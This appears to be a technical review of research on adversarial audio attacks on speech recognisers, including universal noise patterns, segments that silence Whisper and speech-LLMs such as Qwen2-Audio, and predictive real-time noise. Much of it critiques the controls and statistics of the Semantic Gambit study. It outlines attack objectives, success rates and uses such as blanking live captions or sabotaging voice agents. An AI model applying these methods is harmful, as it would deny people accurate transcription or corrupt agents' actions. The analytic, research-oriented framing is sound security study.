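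Most of these patterns were very loud, because Lu and colleagues wanted to find out whether such patterns exist and let them use the full range of 16-bit audio. The noise they mixed into speech for the transducer and the CTC recogniser peaked at twice the level of the speech. Against the encoder-decoder recogniser, noise placed before the speech needed a peak only about 3% as high as the speech's. That recogniser transcribed 67% of utterances as "to be or not to be", but the success rate fell below 2% when Lu and colleagues added "that is the question" to the target.

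### Noise that tolerates bad timing

Neekhara and colleagues lined their pattern up with the start of each recording. A live attacker cannot do this, because nobody knows exactly when a person will begin to speak. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, therefore included the uncertainty in the optimisation. They computed a pulse shorter than a second that pushes a recogniser towards a command the attacker has chosen. In outline, the attacker looks for

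the δ that minimises the average of L(M(x + δ delayed by s), target) over many recordings x and many delays s.

A pulse that works only at one exact moment scores badly on this average, so the optimisation favours pulses that work at any point in the speech. Li and colleagues report average success rates of over 89.6% indoors and 76.0% inside vehicles with loud engine and road noise.

These rates do not apply to captions. A command recogniser makes one decision about a short clip, and a single pulse can change it. A transcription system makes at least fifteen decisions about a fifteen-word sentence, most of them about sounds that the pulse does not overlap. An attacker could repeat the pulse throughout the sentence, but that would produce almost continuous noise.

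### Silencing the recogniser before anyone speaks

In an encoder-decoder recogniser, one decision does control the entire transcript, namely the decision to stop writing. Whisper's vocabulary includes a marker that means the text has ended. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that makes Whisper choose this marker as its very first output:

the segment a that maximises the probability that the first token is the end marker, given a followed by x, over many recordings x.

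The resulting segment lasts 0.64 seconds, sounds roughly like static and is quieter than typical speech. Raina and colleagues computed one segment for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest (39 million parameters) to the medium size (769 million). When placed before the speech, the segments produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of test recordings. A random segment of the same length had no effect.

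The recordings that the attack failed to silence were mostly long. With the medium model, they averaged 43 words, against 17 for the rest, and their transcripts still lost many words. The segments also worked on talks, broadcasts and other speech they had not been trained on. They worked less well when Whisper was translating. The medium model's segment silenced only 10.5% of French recordings being translated into English. Raina and colleagues also found that a segment is unlikely to work on a model it was not computed for, because each model has its own acoustic equivalent of the end marker.

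Larger recognisers built on language models need a longer adversarial segment to silence them. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which join a speech encoder to a language model with seven or eight billion parameters. A 0.64-second segment did not silence Qwen2-Audio on any of the test recordings, but it raised the WER from 6.6% to 22.1%. A 1.6-second segment silenced the model on 95.5% of the recordings, and a 3.2-second segment silenced it on all of them.

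Granite-Speech was harder to silence, depending on how it chose its words. With greedy search, a recogniser takes the most likely token at each step, so it stops as soon as that token is the end marker. With beam search, it keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the best at the end, so a candidate that continued past that point can still be chosen. A 3.2-second segment silenced Granite-Speech on 98.5% of recordings with greedy search and 46.0% with a beam of five. Doubling the segment to 6.4 seconds raised the beam-search figure to 81.1%. Ma and colleagues also trained segments to silence only some speakers, such as women or speakers of one language, while leaving other speakers' transcripts intact. Such an attack on a caption system would be harder to notice, because the captions would work normally whenever someone outside the chosen group tested them.

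How much this threatens live transcription depends on how the software uses the recogniser. Some systems imitate streaming by repeatedly transcribing the growing recording. A segment at the start of the recording would be included every time, so playing it once could keep the captions blank until the software begins a new recording. Voxtral Realtime produces output at a fixed rate, so an attacker could silence it only by keeping it producing placeholders for as long as the person talks. This is closer to the task Lu and colleagues found hard with a transducer.

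### Recognisers the attacker has never seen

Fixed noise that works on commercial services has so far been loud. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed a universal noise pattern on a small Whisper model and tested it on three Chinese services. Using nearly the same criterion as Neekhara and colleagues, they succeeded on 84% of clips with Tencent's service, 84% with Alibaba's and 60% with iFlytek's. Any wrong transcript counted as success, but they trained the noise towards one fixed target phrase because they found that a steady target makes the noise transfer better.

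The SNR was about −7 dB, so the noise had five times the energy of the speech, about 500 times as much as Semantic Gambit allows. Sun and colleagues' claim of "superior imperceptibility" holds only against two earlier attacks on recognisers, which had SNRs of −10 and −22 dB. Their attacked speech scored 1.63 on an automated estimate of sound quality that runs from 1 to 5. Removing the optimisation term meant to hide the noise beneath the louder parts of the speech lowered the score only to 1.625.

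A caller who wants privacy can do better, because a caller controls the speech before it leaves the device. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, built a program called AudioShield that sits between the microphone and the calling software. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the incoming speech into a list of numbers called a latent code.
2. The program adds a fixed offset, computed in advance, to the code.
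3. A decoder turns the altered code back into speech.

The offset is the same for every utterance, but the change in the sound depends on the speech. The decoder's output still tends to sound like a voice. Jin and colleagues report that the method protected over 75% of speech on each of seven recognisers, including services from Google and Amazon and two based on language models. In a live end-to-end test, the average was 87.5%.

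AudioShield avoids the causal constraint by delaying the speech. It alters each stretch of speech before sending it on, so it never has to predict what comes next. An attacker with a loudspeaker cannot delay someone else's voice, and a person speaking aloud near an unwanted microphone cannot delay their own, so both have to use noise fixed in advance or predict the upcoming speech.

### Choosing when to make a noise

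Gong and colleagues built an early predictive attack against a small recogniser that sorts one-second clips into ten commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". The attack adds five 10-millisecond bursts of noise and controls only their timing.

Gong and colleagues first ran a slow offline search on more than 20,000 clips to get examples of good timing. For each clip, the search started with ten sets of five start times. Over 75 rounds, it kept and varied the sets that most reduced the recogniser's confidence in the correct word, which took around 750 runs of the recogniser per clip. The search needs the recogniser's confidence scores but not its gradients, so an attacker could use it against an online service that reveals those scores.

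They then trained a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything it has heard, to imitate the search without hearing the full clip. During an attack the network does the following every 10 milliseconds:

1. Take in the newest sound and update the summary.
2. Predict the five start times that the offline search would have chosen for the complete clip.
3. If any of those times has arrived or already passed, emit that burst at once.

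The real-time attack changed the recogniser's answer in up to 43.5% of trials, compared with 90.5% for the offline search. On clips that the recogniser itself had not been trained on, the real-time attack's best rate was 42.2%. Both of these best rates came from bursts at the maximum amplitude the recording format allows. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, five such bursts carry about 20 times the energy of the whole one-second clip. Gong and colleagues compare the sound to the buzzing of a faulty loudspeaker.

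Gong and colleagues also measured how far the bursts fell from the times the search had chosen. The average error was 0.1135 seconds, eleven times the length of a burst. When the network heard the complete clip before predicting, the average error was 0.1091 seconds. On these figures, having to act early accounts for only about 4% of the timing error, and they conclude that the main problem is that the network imitates the search imperfectly.

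Part of that imperfection comes from the search, which gives different answers for the same clip when it starts from different random numbers. Suppose bursts at 0.2 seconds and 0.6 seconds would do equal damage, and the search is equally likely to pick either. Gong and colleagues trained their network to minimise the squared timing error, so its best prediction is 0.4 seconds, where a burst may do nothing. Timing error is therefore a poor measure of lost damage, because a burst far from the search's choice may fall on another good moment, while a fairly close one may miss. Gong and colleagues do not report how often the network would succeed if it could hear the full clip first, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 43.5% and 90.5% comes from the causal constraint.

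### Predicting half a second of noise from two seconds of speech

Chiquier and colleagues extended prediction from ten commands to unrestricted speech, in a system they call Neural Voice Camouflage. They also dropped imitation. Their generator g never sees an example of good noise, and they train it directly on the damage it does. In the notation used for PGD, they look for

the g that maximises the average of L(M(x + δ), y), where the noise from time t to t + 0.5 s is g(the speech from t − 2.5 s to t − 0.5 s).

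The delay is the half-second gap between the speech and the noise. The generator, a 13-layer convolutional network, turns a spectrogram of the speech into 8,000 sound samples. A final step keeps the samples within the loudness limit.

The transcripts in LibriSpeech do not record when each word occurs, so Chiquier and colleagues could not compute a loss for each half-second separately. Instead, they ran the generator over a whole recording, joined the pieces of noise, added them to the speech and computed one loss for the full transcript. They used the gradient of that loss to update the generator but not the recogniser. Training on 100 hours of speech took about two days on eight graphics processors. Once trained, the generator produces each half-second of noise in one pass, so the computation takes 14 milliseconds.

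Chiquier and colleagues consider it infeasible to predict the coming speech and then compute noise to suit it, because speech can continue in too many ways. A network trained to predict the waveform would have the same problem as the network that imitated start times. If several continuations are possible, the guess with the smallest average error is a blend that resembles none of them. The generator avoids this problem because its training rewards any noise that raises the loss. Spectrograms of the noise show patterns that resemble formants, the bands of strong energy that distinguish one vowel from another. The generator seems to have learned to add misleading traces of speech.

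The table gives the main results, with all noise capped at 0.8% of the loudest speech sample. For "Stale PGD", Chiquier and colleagues used PGD to compute noise for one stretch of speech, then played it over the next. The noise for "Full PGD" was computed from the complete recording.

| Noise | WER on DeepSpeech | CER on DeepSpeech | WER on Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
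| Random | 12.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Stale PGD | 20.5% | 7.8% | 44.4% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| Full PGD | 100.9% | 68.4% | 94.5% |

On DeepSpeech, the predicted noise produced a WER nearly four times that of stale PGD and approaching that of full PGD. About half of the characters were wrong, so the errors were not just small misspellings. The attack was much weaker on Wav2Vec 2.0, for which Chiquier and colleagues did not retrain the generator. Stale PGD did more damage there, but it used Wav2Vec 2.0's own gradients and would have been too slow for live use on either recogniser.

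The comparison lacks a universal perturbation. Chiquier and colleagues set such attacks aside because a defender could subtract a known pattern. That is a fair objection to relying on one, but not a reason to leave it out of the measurements. Neekhara and colleagues' quietest pattern had a relative peak of 0.8%, almost the same as the predicted noise, and produced an average CER of 64% on their version of DeepSpeech, compared with 51.4% for the predicted noise. The figures cannot be used to tell which attack is stronger, because they come from different recordings and different versions of the recogniser, and Neekhara and colleagues counted changes from the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio instead of errors against the true words. Still, a fixed pattern might have done as well on DeepSpeech as noise predicted from two seconds of sound.

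The 80.2% WER may also overstate the damage to live captions. The system plays nothing for the first 2.5 seconds of an utterance, so in a ten-second utterance with evenly spaced words, a quarter of the words come before the noise. If the recogniser transcribed those with its usual WER of 11.3%, the rest would need a WER of about 103%, higher than full PGD achieved on complete utterances, to give 80.2% overall. Some of the damage may therefore have spread back to words spoken before the noise began, which can happen if a recogniser processes a finished recording as a whole. A streaming recogniser would already have displayed those words.

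DeepSpeech and the ten-command recogniser are now outdated. Even without an attack, DeepSpeech got about one word in nine wrong on audiobook readings, while Nemotron, NVIDIA's streaming recogniser, gets about one in forty wrong on similar material. Attack research now usually targets Whisper, commercial services and recognisers built on language models. In 2026, Sun and colleagues still included DeepSpeech2, a later version of DeepSpeech, and their noise succeeded on every clip.

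*VSMask* (2023) predicts noise to add to live speech to stop software from cloning the speaker's voice. A fixed pattern of noise can also mislead systems that identify people by voice. Sun and colleagues' pattern made six of these systems name a chosen person for at least 99.9% of clips, and it also spoiled the transcript. Misleading identification systems takes less noise than misleading speech recognisers. In the same tests, an older fixed pattern with an SNR of about 22 dB misled the identification system it was built for on 99% of clips but had almost no effect on any speech recogniser.

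### What the generator learned from the speech

Chiquier and colleagues tested whether the generator had learned one noise pattern that works on any utterance. They swapped the noise between utterances by different speakers, repeating or cutting it to fit. The WER on DeepSpeech fell from 80.2% to 35.0% and the CER from 51.4% to 19.9%, so the noise must depend on the utterance it was made for.

The 35.0% after the swap is still far above the 11.3% for clean speech, so about a third of the added damage required no knowledge of the utterance. A pattern optimised to work on every utterance would presumably do better than noise made for a different one, so the swap test probably understates what an attacker could achieve without listening.

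The test also doesn't show whether the generator is predicting the next sounds or fitting its noise to the speaker's voice, because swapping noise between speakers changes the pitch, accent and speaking rate as well as the words. Swapping noise between two utterances by the same person would help to separate these explanations. If the WER stayed high, the generator would mostly be using the voice, and an attacker could do nearly as well with a few seconds of any earlier recording of that person as by listening live.

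A second delay test gives some support to the idea that the attack anticipates speech. Chiquier and colleagues trained a new generator for each delay, which removes the mistiming that confounded their test with a single generator. The WER still fell as the delay grew. Some of the fall is because later noise covers less of the utterance, but one would also expect a fall if older sound is less useful for predicting upcoming speech.

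Very common words such as "the", "our" and "they" were the hardest to disrupt, and a few less common short words, such as "held" and "often", were barely affected. Longer words were generally easier to disrupt, and "remembered" became almost unrecognisable. Chiquier and colleagues suggest that long words have more structure over time for the generator to predict. A simpler explanation is that long words have more letters for noise to spoil. If noise spoils each letter independently with a probability of 10%, a three-letter word comes through intact 73% of the time and a ten-letter word only 35%.

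They consider it a minor weakness that common words such as "the" and "our" are still transcribed correctly, because these words carry little information. This is reasonable for a speaker who wants privacy, but short words can be important to someone sabotaging a voice agent. An attack that mainly ruins long words could leave a caller's "no" or the digits of an account number intact.

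## How much the word forecast contributes

Semantic Gambit gives its noise generator the prefix audio, a transcript of the prefix and the forecast. At its best setting, a one-second prefix with no delay, the WER was about three times that of the earlier acoustic-only attack. Xie and colleagues attribute up to 20 points of WER to the text. To support this, they ran five other attacks on the same recogniser, a large CTC version of Wav2Vec 2.0, with the same loudness limit and three-second target window.

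### What each comparison isolates

The universal perturbation, here a three-second pattern, measures what an attacker can do without listening to the speaker. Neural Voice Camouflage was also rebuilt with its original convolutional network, but trained against Wav2Vec 2.0.

The text-free generator has the same network, training and sound input as Semantic Gambit, but zeros replace all the text. Comparing the two measures what the text adds. Another version receives the true upcoming words instead of the forecast, which should show how much wrong guesses weaken the attack. Those words are the recogniser's own transcript of the clean target window, cut to 15 tokens to match the forecast. Xie and colleagues treat PGD, which has the complete recording, as an upper bound.

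Every attack was tested with prefixes of one, two, three and four seconds and with three delays. The table gives the word error rate (WER) averaged over the four prefix lengths. The WER for clean speech is about 2%.

| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt Camouflage | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Text-free generator | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
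| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| True upcoming words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| PGD | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

The claim of a threefold improvement depends on a comparison with the rebuilt Camouflage, which is too weak to be a useful baseline. With a two-second prefix and no delay, it produced a WER of 2.16%, against 2.02% for clean speech, so its noise had almost no effect. The original noise of Chiquier and colleagues raised the WER of a Wav2Vec 2.0 recogniser to 28.0% without any training on that recogniser, although it covered most of each utterance. The rebuilt version also did worse than the universal perturbation in all twelve settings. A generator can always match a universal perturbation by producing the same fixed pattern for every input, so the rebuilt version was probably poorly trained.

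The text-free generator is a fairer comparison, though it also scored below the universal perturbation in three settings. Semantic Gambit had its largest leads in two of these, the ones with one-second and two-second prefixes and no delay.

### Only the longest delay is achievable

The text adds 12.3 points with no delay, 2.2 at half a second and 2.8 at one second. The measured pipeline needs about 0.66 seconds, so the attack as built can meet only the one-second delay. Its realistic lead over the text-free generator is therefore about 3 points instead of 12. Semantic Gambit's lead at one second is about 2 points if we compare it with the better of the text-free generator and the universal perturbation at each prefix length.

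Even this comparison is biased towards the forecast, because it gives both attackers the same delay. The generator runs in about three milliseconds, so an attacker who doesn't wait for a language model can start sooner. If recording and playback take half a second, as Chiquier and colleagues allowed, the text-free attacker could work at a delay of half a second, where its average WER is 17.1%. Semantic Gambit would need slightly more than a second, and at one second its average is 17.0%. The two averages come from slightly different sets of utterances, but they suggest that the added delay roughly cancels out the benefit of the forecast.

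Xie and colleagues expect a smaller language model or better software to shorten the delay considerably. A moderate speed-up would probably not help much, because in their results the lead is no larger with a half-second delay than with a one-second delay, and is large only with no delay.

### Three seconds of noise in a nine-second utterance

The three-second window limits how far the WER of a whole utterance can rise. Suppose that an utterance lasts T seconds, that its words are evenly spaced, and that the noise ruins every word in the target window while the rest keep their clean error rate c. The WER is then

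3/T + (1 − 3/T) · c.

With c at 2%, this gives a WER of 51% for a six-second utterance and 31% for a ten-second one. WER can be higher only if the recogniser inserts extra words or makes mistakes outside the window.

Xie and colleagues do not give the average length of their test utterances, but their counts allow an estimate. They used 1,850 utterances of at least four seconds and 859 of at least eight, and the count falls by 17% or 18% with each extra second. If the count keeps falling at that rate, the average utterance is about 5.2 seconds longer than the minimum length. The 1,850 utterances in the quickest setting would then average 9.2 seconds, for which the formula gives 34%. The reported WER of 35.6% is slightly higher, so the noise produced about as many errors as there were words in the target window.

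Insertions almost certainly contributed. In that setting the WER rose by at least 100 points on 14.6% of utterances, even though the first second of each was free of noise. On Common Voice, a collection of short recordings by volunteers, the median rise was 183 points. One likely cause is that the noise splits words into fragments. If "remembered" comes out as "re mem bad", that counts as one substitution and two insertions in the WER, although a person reading the captions loses only one word.

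By the same estimate, the realistic gain is small. At a delay of one second, the 2.8-point lead over the text-free generator corresponds to about 10% of the words in the target window. A three-second window holds about eight words, so adding the text causes less than one extra word error per window.

### How much results vary between training runs

A difference of 3 points could be due to chance variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues trained each generator once, with a fixed random seed, so they did not measure this variation. Their confidence intervals cover only variation between utterances.

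The tested settings happen to allow a rough check of how much the forecast contributes. A one-second prefix with a one-second delay and a two-second prefix with no delay both put the noise in the same target window, from second two to second five. The test utterances are also the same, because the minimum length is the same. Two more pairs of settings match in this way, with windows starting at three and four seconds.

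An attack that doesn't use the prefix should score the same in both settings of a pair. PGD's scores differ by at most 0.2 points, but the universal perturbation scored 17.2% and 14.5% in one pair, and 10.6% and 13.1% in another. Xie and colleagues presumably trained a new perturbation for each setting, in which case the gaps come from training.

Attacks that use the prefix should do at least as well with no delay, because the attacker hears the same speech plus one more second. The table compares the two settings for several generators. Designs A, B and C are alternatives that Xie and colleagues built to compare ways of combining sound and text, and they receive the same forecasts as Semantic Gambit. Each cell gives the WER with a one-second delay, followed by the WER with no delay.

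| Generator | Window from 2 s | Window from 3 s | Window from 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 18.9% → 32.7% | 19.0% → 22.7% | 11.3% → 20.6% |
| Design A | 17.3% → 21.2% | 16.6% → 15.0% | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Design B | 17.8% → 20.8% | 28.3% → 16.6% | 12.4% → 17.6% |
| Design C | 21.5% → 11.7% | 14.7% → 16.4% | 21.5% → 15.2% |
| Semantic Gambit against HuBERT | 20.0% → 25.2% | 25.4% → 14.6% | 14.4% → 15.0% |
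| True upcoming words | 21.4% → 19.0% | 23.4% → 16.5% | 12.9% → 12.4% |
| Text-free generator | 14.5% → 12.6% | 13.4% → 14.8% | 11.1% → 19.9% |

In 10 of these 21 comparisons, the attacker heard more but did less damage, by nearly 12 points in one case. Hearing more cannot make the best available noise less effective, so training must have found worse noise in these cases. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the instability at non-zero delays and suspect that it is common to training noise against a CTC recogniser in general.

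With variation on this scale, the lead at a one-second delay could be due to chance. The four differences behind the average are 4.4, 5.5, 0.2 and 1.0 points, too few and too scattered to rule out a true difference of zero. The alternative designs are better evidence that the text helps a little. At the same delay, they average between 16.9% and 18.3%, close to Semantic Gambit and above the text-free generator's 14.2%.

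The same designs give reason to doubt the 12-point lead with no delay. Designs A, B and C and two further modifications of Semantic Gambit average only 18% to 20% without a delay, so five of the six generators with text beat the text-free one by 2 to 5 points. The sixth, Semantic Gambit itself, leads mainly because of two training runs, with prefixes of one and two seconds, that each scored about 20 points above the text-free generator. Xie and colleagues credit its design, in which sound and text interact before the network compresses them. They may be right, but those two runs could also have scored high by chance, and only repeated runs could show whether they did.

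Results on HuBERT add to the doubt. Xie and colleagues say that zero delay gives the strongest attack at every prefix length. This holds for Wav2Vec 2.0, but when they trained the same design against HuBERT, some nonzero delay was stronger at every prefix length, though at two lengths the difference was less than half a point. They do not report results for a text-free generator trained against HuBERT, so it is unknown how much the text contributes there.

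The text also appears to hurt in one setting. With a one-second prefix and a half-second delay, the text-free generator reached 19.6% and Semantic Gambit reached 16.3%. Xie and colleagues suggest a problem with the part of the network that compresses its input into 16 vectors. Designs A and B also compress their input into 16 vectors, yet scored 25.9% and 23.9% in that setting, so an unlucky training run is a simpler explanation.

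### Why would a guess beat the truth?

With no delay, using the forecast worked better than using the true upcoming words at every prefix length, by 10 points on average. If forecasts help by giving the generator information about what the speaker will say next, the true words should have worked better.

Xie and colleagues believe that wrong forecasts keep the generator from fitting its noise too closely to one transcript, so it learns to disrupt a range of plausible sentences. If they are right, the forecast is partly a training aid, and its variety matters more than its accuracy. Text unrelated to the utterance might then work nearly as well, which would undercut the claim that the attack succeeds by anticipating speech.

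The results at a one-second delay do not fit this account well. A training aid should help whatever the delay, but here the true words did better at three of the four prefix lengths. This may be partly because about a third of the forecast covers words spoken before the noise begins, while the true words match the target window exactly. Variation between training runs alone could also explain both results.

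Xie and colleagues could help separate these possibilities by giving the finished Semantic Gambit generator the true words without retraining it. If the WER rose, the generator would be using the text's information about the coming speech. If the WER stayed the same, the text would have been useful mainly during training.

### The shortest prefix gives the largest gain

With no delay, the lead over the text-free generator shrank as the prefix grew, from 20.5 points after one second to 20.1 after two, 7.9 after three and 0.7 after four. This is unexpected, because a language model should forecast better when it has more text, and after one second it has seen only two or three words.

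Some of the decline in Semantic Gambit's WER, from 35.6% to 20.6%, comes from the choice of test utterances. Utterances long enough for a four-second prefix average about 12.2 seconds by the estimate above, so the noise covers a quarter of the speech instead of a third. If the noise had caused errors at the same rate within the window, this change alone would have lowered the WER to about 27%, which is roughly half the decline. But the choice of utterances affects both generators, so it cannot explain why the lead disappears.

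The lead also shrank because the text-free generator improved. The WER it caused rose from 15.2% with a one-second prefix to 19.9% with four seconds, even though its noise covered a smaller share of the speech. It may have used the longer sample of the speaker's voice, or the four-second training run may have happened to go well.

Xie and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a longer stretch of clean speech may help the recogniser decode what follows, but that should have weakened the text-free attack as well. The second is that uncertainty about the sentence grows faster than the extra context can reduce it. This is hard to accept, because with no delay the forecast always begins right after the last word heard, and extra context usually makes the next words easier to predict.

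They did look for faults in the network. Doubling the number of vectors from 16 to 32 lowered the WER at the three shorter prefixes and barely raised it at four seconds, but it also disrupted the part that produces the sound, so they call the test inconclusive. Processing sound and text separately lowered the WER at every prefix length. The training loss did not indicate that generators with longer prefixes needed more training. None of these checks involved training the same generator twice, so they cannot rule out the simplest explanation for the large early gains, which is that two runs were unusually good.

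### How predictable are the next three seconds?

Research on spoken dialogue suggests that forecasts of exact words soon become unreliable. In *Predictive Speech Recognition and End-of-Utterance Detection Towards Spoken Dialog Systems*, Zink, Higuchi and colleagues (2024) hid the last part of audiobook and telephone utterances from a recogniser and had it predict the missing words. When more than 0.3 seconds were missing, an ordinary recogniser had an error rate above 80% on those words. Special training helped, but even the best of five guesses only brought the error rate below 70%. These models were small, but they had to predict at most half a second of speech, whereas Semantic Gambit's language model has to predict three seconds.

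In *Earlybird*, Mahendrakar (2026) trained a small streaming recogniser to write each word before the speaker finishes it and to guess the next two. On audiobooks it got 69% of words right before they ended, mostly because it had already heard how they began. Guesses made with at least 50% confidence were right in time for only about one word in seven. Hearing the first sounds of a word evidently helps a great deal in predicting it, and an attacker that stops listening at the end of the prefix cannot use them.

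Llama 3 8B, Semantic Gambit's language model, is far larger than either of these recognisers and should predict text better. Xie and colleagues don't report how many of its forecast words were right. A generous assumption is that each word has a 50% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. The forecast would then average one correct word before its first mistake. Nearly two words are spoken before the noise can start, so the most reliable part of the forecast has usually passed by then. The rest might still indicate the topic or some likely words, but it would seldom predict the right sound at the right moment.

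This could explain why the lead is so much larger with no delay. But designs A, B and C used the same forecasts, and their average WER did not peak at zero delay, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

Llama 3 may have made better forecasts in these tests because its training data included some of the test sentences, both from the books in LibriSpeech and from Common Voice, which Xie and colleagues used as their second test set. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports that 10,388 of the 32,796 English development and test sentences in Common Voice appear word for word in Wikipedia articles within the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Llama 3 may well have been trained on the same articles.

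Wrong forecasts do little harm in some other systems that use them. *Speculative Speech Recognition by Audio-Prefixed Low-Rank Adaptation of Language Models* (Yusuf, Baskar and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to predict words ahead of a recogniser, which reduces waiting time. *Language Model is a Branch Predictor for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (Yin, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) translates predicted words in advance and redoes the translation if the speaker says something else. An attacker cannot take back noise it has already played, so it needs more accurate forecasts than these systems do.

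An attacker might also be able to skip the written forecast. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that the internal layers of language models that take speech as input carry information about the next word, though less strongly than about the current word. An attacker could feed those layers' activations straight to a noise generator and avoid the slow step of writing out 15 tokens.

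### PGD is not a ceiling here

With no delay, Semantic Gambit also beat PGD at every prefix length. Xie and colleagues conclude that the language channel makes up for what a live attacker cannot hear. But the text-free generator also beat PGD on average at all three delays, so an attack does not need language to beat PGD.

The PGD result also cannot be an upper limit. An attacker with the whole recording could run Semantic Gambit's generator on the first second and play the same noise, so the best attack with full knowledge must reach at least 35.6% in that setting. The 17.0% is only what PGD reached in 40 steps.

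One likely cause is the amount of optimisation. Semantic Gambit's generator was trained with about 28,500 updates, each based on four recordings, and could apply what it learned from one utterance to another, whereas PGD starts afresh each time. The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Chiquier and colleagues ran PGD for only 10 steps on DeepSpeech and it still comfortably beat their predictive attack.

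Maximizing the loss may also lead PGD to spoil fewer words than it could. Reducing the probability of one necessary letter from near certainty to one in a billion adds about 20.7 to the CTC loss but may spoil only one word. Reducing one letter in each of five words to a probability of 10% adds about 11.5 and could spoil all five. PGD would favour the first change because it raises the loss more. The generator is trained to increase the same loss, but its noise has to work on thousands of recordings, which may lead it to disrupt more words.

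A better ceiling would come from starting PGD at Semantic Gambit's noise as well as at several random points, and keeping whichever version caused the most errors. This ceiling could never be lower than Semantic Gambit's score. It would also help to report the loss that each attack reached. If PGD reached a higher loss than Semantic Gambit but caused fewer wrong words, the problem would be the objective. If PGD reached a lower loss, the problem would be the search.

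### The missing controls

The most useful missing control is a generator that receives the transcript of the prefix but no forecast. The text-free generator receives neither, so comparing it with Semantic Gambit cannot show which of the two helps. This matters in practice because transcribing the prefix takes about 6 milliseconds and forecasting takes about 654. If the transcript alone provided the 3 points, an attacker could drop the language model and start the noise more than half a second earlier.

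Xie and colleagues could test whether the content of the forecasts matters by giving each utterance the forecast made for a different one, both in training and in testing. The generator would still receive fluent English of the usual length, but the text would contain no information about the coming words. Chiquier and colleagues ran a similar check when they swapped finished noise between utterances, and the WER fell by more than half.

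Both controls and the existing comparisons would need several training runs with different random seeds. Mahendrakar trained Earlybird with three seeds and found that its WER varied by no more than half a point. One run takes about 15.5 hours on a single graphics processor for Semantic Gambit and 1.4 hours for the text-free generator. Four more runs of each system at each of the four prefix lengths, all with the one-second delay, would take about 270 hours, a little over half of what the published experiments used.

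## How the recogniser's own language prior and look-ahead change the damage

Recognisers can use a language prior, just as the attacker in Semantic Gambit does. The prior can restore a word that noise has obscured, but it can also replace the word the speaker said with another likely one. Look-ahead may also help the recogniser identify unclear words by using clean speech that follows the noise. Xie and colleagues designed their noise mainly for a CTC recogniser that has little language modelling and processes the complete utterance before it produces any text. Live captioning systems often use more language modelling and produce text before the utterance ends.

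### Combining sound and language

A CTC network judges a transcript by how well it fits the sound. Engineers can add a separate language model that rescores the network's best candidates. In a simple version, the recogniser chooses the words with the highest

score = ln P(sound) + λ · ln P(words),

where P(sound) is the probability from the CTC network, P(words) is the probability from the language model, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the engineers set. At λ = 0 the language model has no influence.

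Suppose λ is 0.5 and noise partly covers the word after "book a". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| The caller says | Candidate | P(sound) | P(words) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "book a flight" | flight | 0.3 | 0.05 | −2.70 |
| | fright | 0.6 | 0.0001 | −5.12 |
| "book a flute player" | flute | 0.5 | 0.0001 | −5.30 |
| | flight | 0.2 | 0.05 | −3.11 |

In the first case, the noise makes the audio match "fright" better than "flight", but the language model restores "flight". In the second case, the audio still matches "flute" better, but the recogniser outputs "flight". If it waited for "player" before committing to a word, the language model could compare "flute player" with "flight player" and might correct the mistake.

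With these figures, the language model gives "flight" a 22-fold advantage over either rival. To turn "flight" into "fright", the noise must make the acoustic probability of "fright" more than 22 times that of "flight". It can turn "flute" into "flight" by raising the acoustic probability of "flight" to only about 1/22 of that of "flute". The prior therefore makes predictable words harder to corrupt and surprising words easier. It has little effect on the digits of an account number, which are all about equally likely.

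This could limit what an attacker gains from a forecast. Forecasts are most often right about predictable words, which are also the words a recogniser's language model can best restore. The recogniser also has an advantage over the attacker because it can use everything said up to the doubtful word. Xie and colleagues report no test with a language model added to their CTC recognisers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

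### When the language model adds errors

Chiquier and colleagues tested the language model that normally comes with DeepSpeech as a defence against Neural Voice Camouflage. They describe retraining their noise generator for the other defences they tried but not for this one, so they probably used the original noise.

| Noise | WER without the language model | WER with it | CER without it | CER with it |
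|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 9.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Random, at the attack's loudness limit | 12.8% | 11.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Random, more than 12 times the amplitude | 47.1% | 30.7% | 23.3% | 6.9% |
| Stale PGD | 20.5% | 17.2% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 87.6% | 51.4% | 49.0% |
| Full PGD | 100.9% | 100.5% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The language model helped with clean speech, random noise and stale PGD, but it raised the WER under Camouflage by 7.4 points. Chiquier and colleagues found in the transcripts that the model was splitting non-existent words into two real ones. If a speaker says "forgotten" and the network outputs "forgodden", the transcript has one wrong word and two wrong letters. A language model that gives real words higher probability might change this to "forgot ten", which has only one wrong character, the extra space, but two word errors, a substitution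 and an insertion.

Chiquier and colleagues say that the character error rate (CER) followed a similar trend, but in their results it fell from 51.4% to 49.0%. The fall is small and, oddly, faint random noise appears to give a lower CER than clean speech when the language model is on. Still, the CER results don't suggest that the transcript moved further from what the speaker said. Much of the rise in WER may come from the way WER counts split words.

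The split words could still cause more trouble in practice, because "ten" looks like a normal word and a voice agent might act on it. A reader would recognise "forgodden" as an error, and an agent probably couldn't use it.

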